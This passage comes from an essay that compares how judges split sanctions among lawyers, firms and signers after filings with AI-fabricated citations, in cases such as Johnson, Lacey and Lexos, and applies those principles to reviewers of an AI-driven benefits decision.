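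Each of them had assumed somebody else was checking. The drafter didn't normally check citations that his supervisors added. The group leader said he wouldn't have expected the drafter to, because whoever added a citation was supposed to verify it. This arrangement fails when the person who adds a citation doesn't verify it, because nobody else does.

The firm asked for leniency partly because real cases supported the same legal points as the fake ones. Manasco called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to consider it. She also thought a lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to use AI without checking its output. Disregarding the luck is a good way to avoid outcome bias, since the lawyers were equally careless whether or not their legal points were correct.

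Giving all three lawyers the same sanctions is harder to justify. Only the partner who used ChatGPT knew where the citations came from, and he was breaking his firm's policy. Manasco argued that fines had failed to deter lawyers from filing fake citations, which is a reason for harsher sanctions but not for equal ones. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach*, a commentary on the case, argues for a more calibrated approach.

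Manasco had further reasons to be severe with the group leader. He was the most senior lawyer on the case, and he asked to be excused from the hearing about three hours after she ordered the lawyers to explain the citations. Neither was true of the drafter, who took full responsibility at the hearing. The drafter's sanction therefore looks the harshest relative to his conduct, though the licensing bodies can still treat the three lawyers differently.

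Manasco released two other lawyers whose names were on the motions. One was a junior lawyer who had received drafts by email but hadn't worked on them, and there was no evidence that he had let anyone use his signature. The drafter had added the other lawyer's name by mistake. An employer should be equally careful with an approval log, because a name in it doesn't prove that the person approved anything.

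At least one later case in the same district, *State National v. Dimon Treadwell USA* (2026), cites Manasco's order in support of a serious sanction for fake quotations.

### When the firm pays

Rule 11 makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, but judges have reached very different results.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms paid the sanctions, and no individual lawyer had to pay. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who copied its legal research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research before filing it, according to the order filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (Today's General Counsel,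 2025) reports that nine of the brief's 27 citations were flawed. After a warning about errors, the lawyers submitted a revised version that still contained several.

The special master, a retired judge handling part of the case, ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them. The ABA Journal reports that he also struck the brief and barred further discovery on the issue it addressed. He called the affair a "collective debacle" but did not penalise the individual lawyers. They had apologised and taken responsibility, according to Daily Journal's *Law firms sanctioned for using AI to cite fake cases in federal lawsuit* (2025).

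Making the firms pay makes sense when work passes between two organisations and neither has arranged for anyone to check it. But that doesn't justify sparing the individual lawyers all sanctions, especially when they filed more errors after being warned. The client also lost the brief and the chance to pursue that discovery because of its lawyers' mistakes.

Judges Rankin and Manasco did not sanction the firms. Morgan & Morgan had trained its staff not to use the AI tool the way the drafter did, and it afterward added a warning that users must verify the output. Since June 2023, Butler Snow had required lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research and to check the results fully. It later paid another firm to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and the review found no more fabrications.

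Manasco was arguably too generous to Butler Snow. The firm had warned its lawyers clearly, but the group leader's account showed that nobody in his group routinely checked citations a supervisor had added. The firm promised to check every citation before filing only after the incident. An organisation should get less credit for a rule if its staff don't follow it and its managers haven't noticed.

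### Five lawyers in Kansas

The most detailed attempt to divide sanctions is the Kansas order in *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a patent dispute in which five lawyers from three firms signed two documents in July 2025. One of the lawyers, who had more than 30 years' experience, had asked ChatGPT to find cases that supported his argument. He later told it to write, as a judge, an order in his client's favour. He checked none of the results, which included a nonexistent case and several invented quotations.

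His mother and aunt were seriously ill at the time, and both died that summer. Judge Julie Robinson was sympathetic but pointed out that he could have asked the court for more time or a colleague for help. He said that he alone was to blame and asked her not to sanction the others. She sanctioned them anyway because all five lawyers had signed the filing without checking it.

The lawyer who used ChatGPT received the heaviest sanction, including a $5,000 fine. Robinson fined the lead lawyer and a senior colleague $3,000 each because they had never looked at the documents. Their firm's ban on AI didn't excuse them, because Robinson thought a ban was inadequate without training, enforcement or a way to verify citations, particularly since it didn't cover lawyers from other firms. Because the lead lawyer also ran the firm, she ordered him to introduce procedures to ensure accurate citations.

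The fourth lawyer was an associate, the most junior of the five. He had made small edits to the document that contained most of the errors, but his superiors hadn't asked or expected him to check its legal content. Robinson found that he had broken Rule 11 by signing without making a reasonable inquiry, but also that his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". She publicly admonished him, as she did the others, but didn't fine him.

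The local lawyer received the documents on the day they were due. He read them in full but didn't check the citations, although he had found and corrected an incomplete citation in an earlier filing. Robinson fined him $1,000, a third of what the two lawyers who hadn't read anything had to pay.

It is unclear how much of that difference was due to reading the documents. The local lawyer also admitted that checking was his duty, apologised, and stopped acting as local counsel for out-of-state lawyers for a year. Robinson wrote that she gave his admission great weight, whereas the two who hadn't read the documents showed no remorse. In Wyoming, two lawyers who hadn't read the document but were candid also paid $1,000 each. This suggests that candour accounted for most of the difference, although different judges imposed the fines a year apart.

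An apology doesn't help much if the rest of the lawyer's account undermines it. The lawyer who used ChatGPT apologised but also claimed he had written about 95% of the document himself. Robinson rejected that claim because all the cases the lawyer cited on the specific issue had come from ChatGPT.

Candour can also help a judge work out who did what. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon case from December 2025 in which three briefs contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The lawyers offered no explanation, and it emerged only later that one of their clients may have helped produce the fakes. The judge noted the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse", but a full explanation at the start would have helped the court more than remorse.

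The main results are as follows.

| Case | Lawyer who supplied the false material | Other lawyers | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Shared a $5,000 penalty | Signer who hadn't checked: shared the same penalty | Shared the same penalty |
| *Wadsworth* (2025) | $3,000, removed from the case | Two who signed unread: $1,000 each | No sanction |
| *Lacey* (2025) | No personal sanction | No personal sanction | $31,100 between two firms |
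| *Johnson* (2025) | Reprimand, disqualification, referral | Signer and group leader: the same. Two others: released | Released |
| *Mattox* (2025) | $3,000 | Didn't sign: $2,000. Signed without reviewing: $1,000 | – |
| *Lexos* (2026) | $5,000, removed from the case, must report himself to state regulators | Two who signed unread: $3,000 each. Read but didn't check: $1,000. Associate: admonished only | Lead lawyer must introduce checks at his firm |

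### The Justice Department's findings

In November 2026, the US Justice Department's ethics office published findings of misconduct against two of the department's lawyers. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg Law, describes two separate incidents. One lawyer used AI to draft a court filing that contained invented quotations, then misled the court about it. The office found that this lawyer had broken the rules "knowingly and intentionally". The other lawyer uploaded documents to a public AI program in breach of a protective order, which the office called reckless.

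The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility referred both cases to a unit that can recommend discipline by state bars. The outcome could still change, and the office says in its *Investigative Summaries* that it may update the published summaries to reflect later decisions.

These findings show an employer grading misconduct by what the person knew, though they don't show how to divide blame for one document. According to Bloomberg Law, the first summary matches the case of a federal lawyer in North Carolina who lost his job in March. Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine* reports that the judge also required every attorney in the lawyer's office to take two courses on professional conduct. That requirement is reasonable as a way to prevent more errors, but it would be unfair as a punishment for colleagues who had nothing to do with the filing.

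### How far the comparison holds

The lawyers had much more control over their work than the caseworker in the benefit case. As Robinson pointed out, they could have asked for more time or declined to sign, whereas the caseworker had to meet her quota.

Invented citations, like the fabricated references in South Africa, are much easier to catch than merged records. An employer therefore can't infer that a reviewer who missed a merged record was careless just because judges consider lawyers careless when they miss fake cases.

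Lawyers are also licensed, and their signature on a filing has had a settled legal meaning for decades. Most reviewers of AI-driven decisions have no comparable duty, and their employer decides what their approval means.

The judges were also better placed to be fair than the benefits agency is, because they hadn't designed the law firms' procedures and could criticise them without criticising themselves. The fines, like the Robodebt penalties, were mild compared with the caseworker's dismissal.

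Some of the judges' principles still apply. Trusting a colleague doesn't excuse someone who was supposed to check and had time to do so. The team leader, who approved a file without opening it, is therefore like the two Kansas lawyers who never read what they signed. If the team leader admitted this promptly, a lighter penalty would be reasonable.

The caseworker most resembles the Kansas associate, because her superiors also made a proper check impractical. Her case is stronger because she did try to check the file. Rule 11 requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and a person with two minutes can't reasonably do much. Robinson's emphasis on remorse doesn't apply to her, because the lawyers had all broken a rule and she may have done nothing wrong.

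The quality officer noticed the mismatched birth dates and approved the document anyway. None of the lawyers who merely signed these filings had knowingly approved a fake citation. The officer's conduct is closer to that of the lawyers in *Mata*, who stood by their fake cases after others had questioned them, so the officer should expect a heavier penalty than the lawyers who signed filings without reading them.

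Judges were harder on drafters because the drafters had chosen to use AI and had put its output into the document. In the benefit case, their closest equivalents are the people who chose the system and let it merge records, not the caseworker, even though she was the first person to approve the decision. Those people may deserve more blame than any reviewer who had no part in that choice, depending on what they knew about the system's errors.

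Robinson's way of investigating is also worth copying. Although the lawyer who used ChatGPT had already confessed, she ordered all five lawyers to explain their roles in writing under penalty of perjury. She learned from their answers that two senior lawyers had never looked at the documents and that an associate had signed work he wasn't supposed to question. A federal judge did something similar in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi records that all four lawyers on the case had to show why they shouldn't face sanctions.
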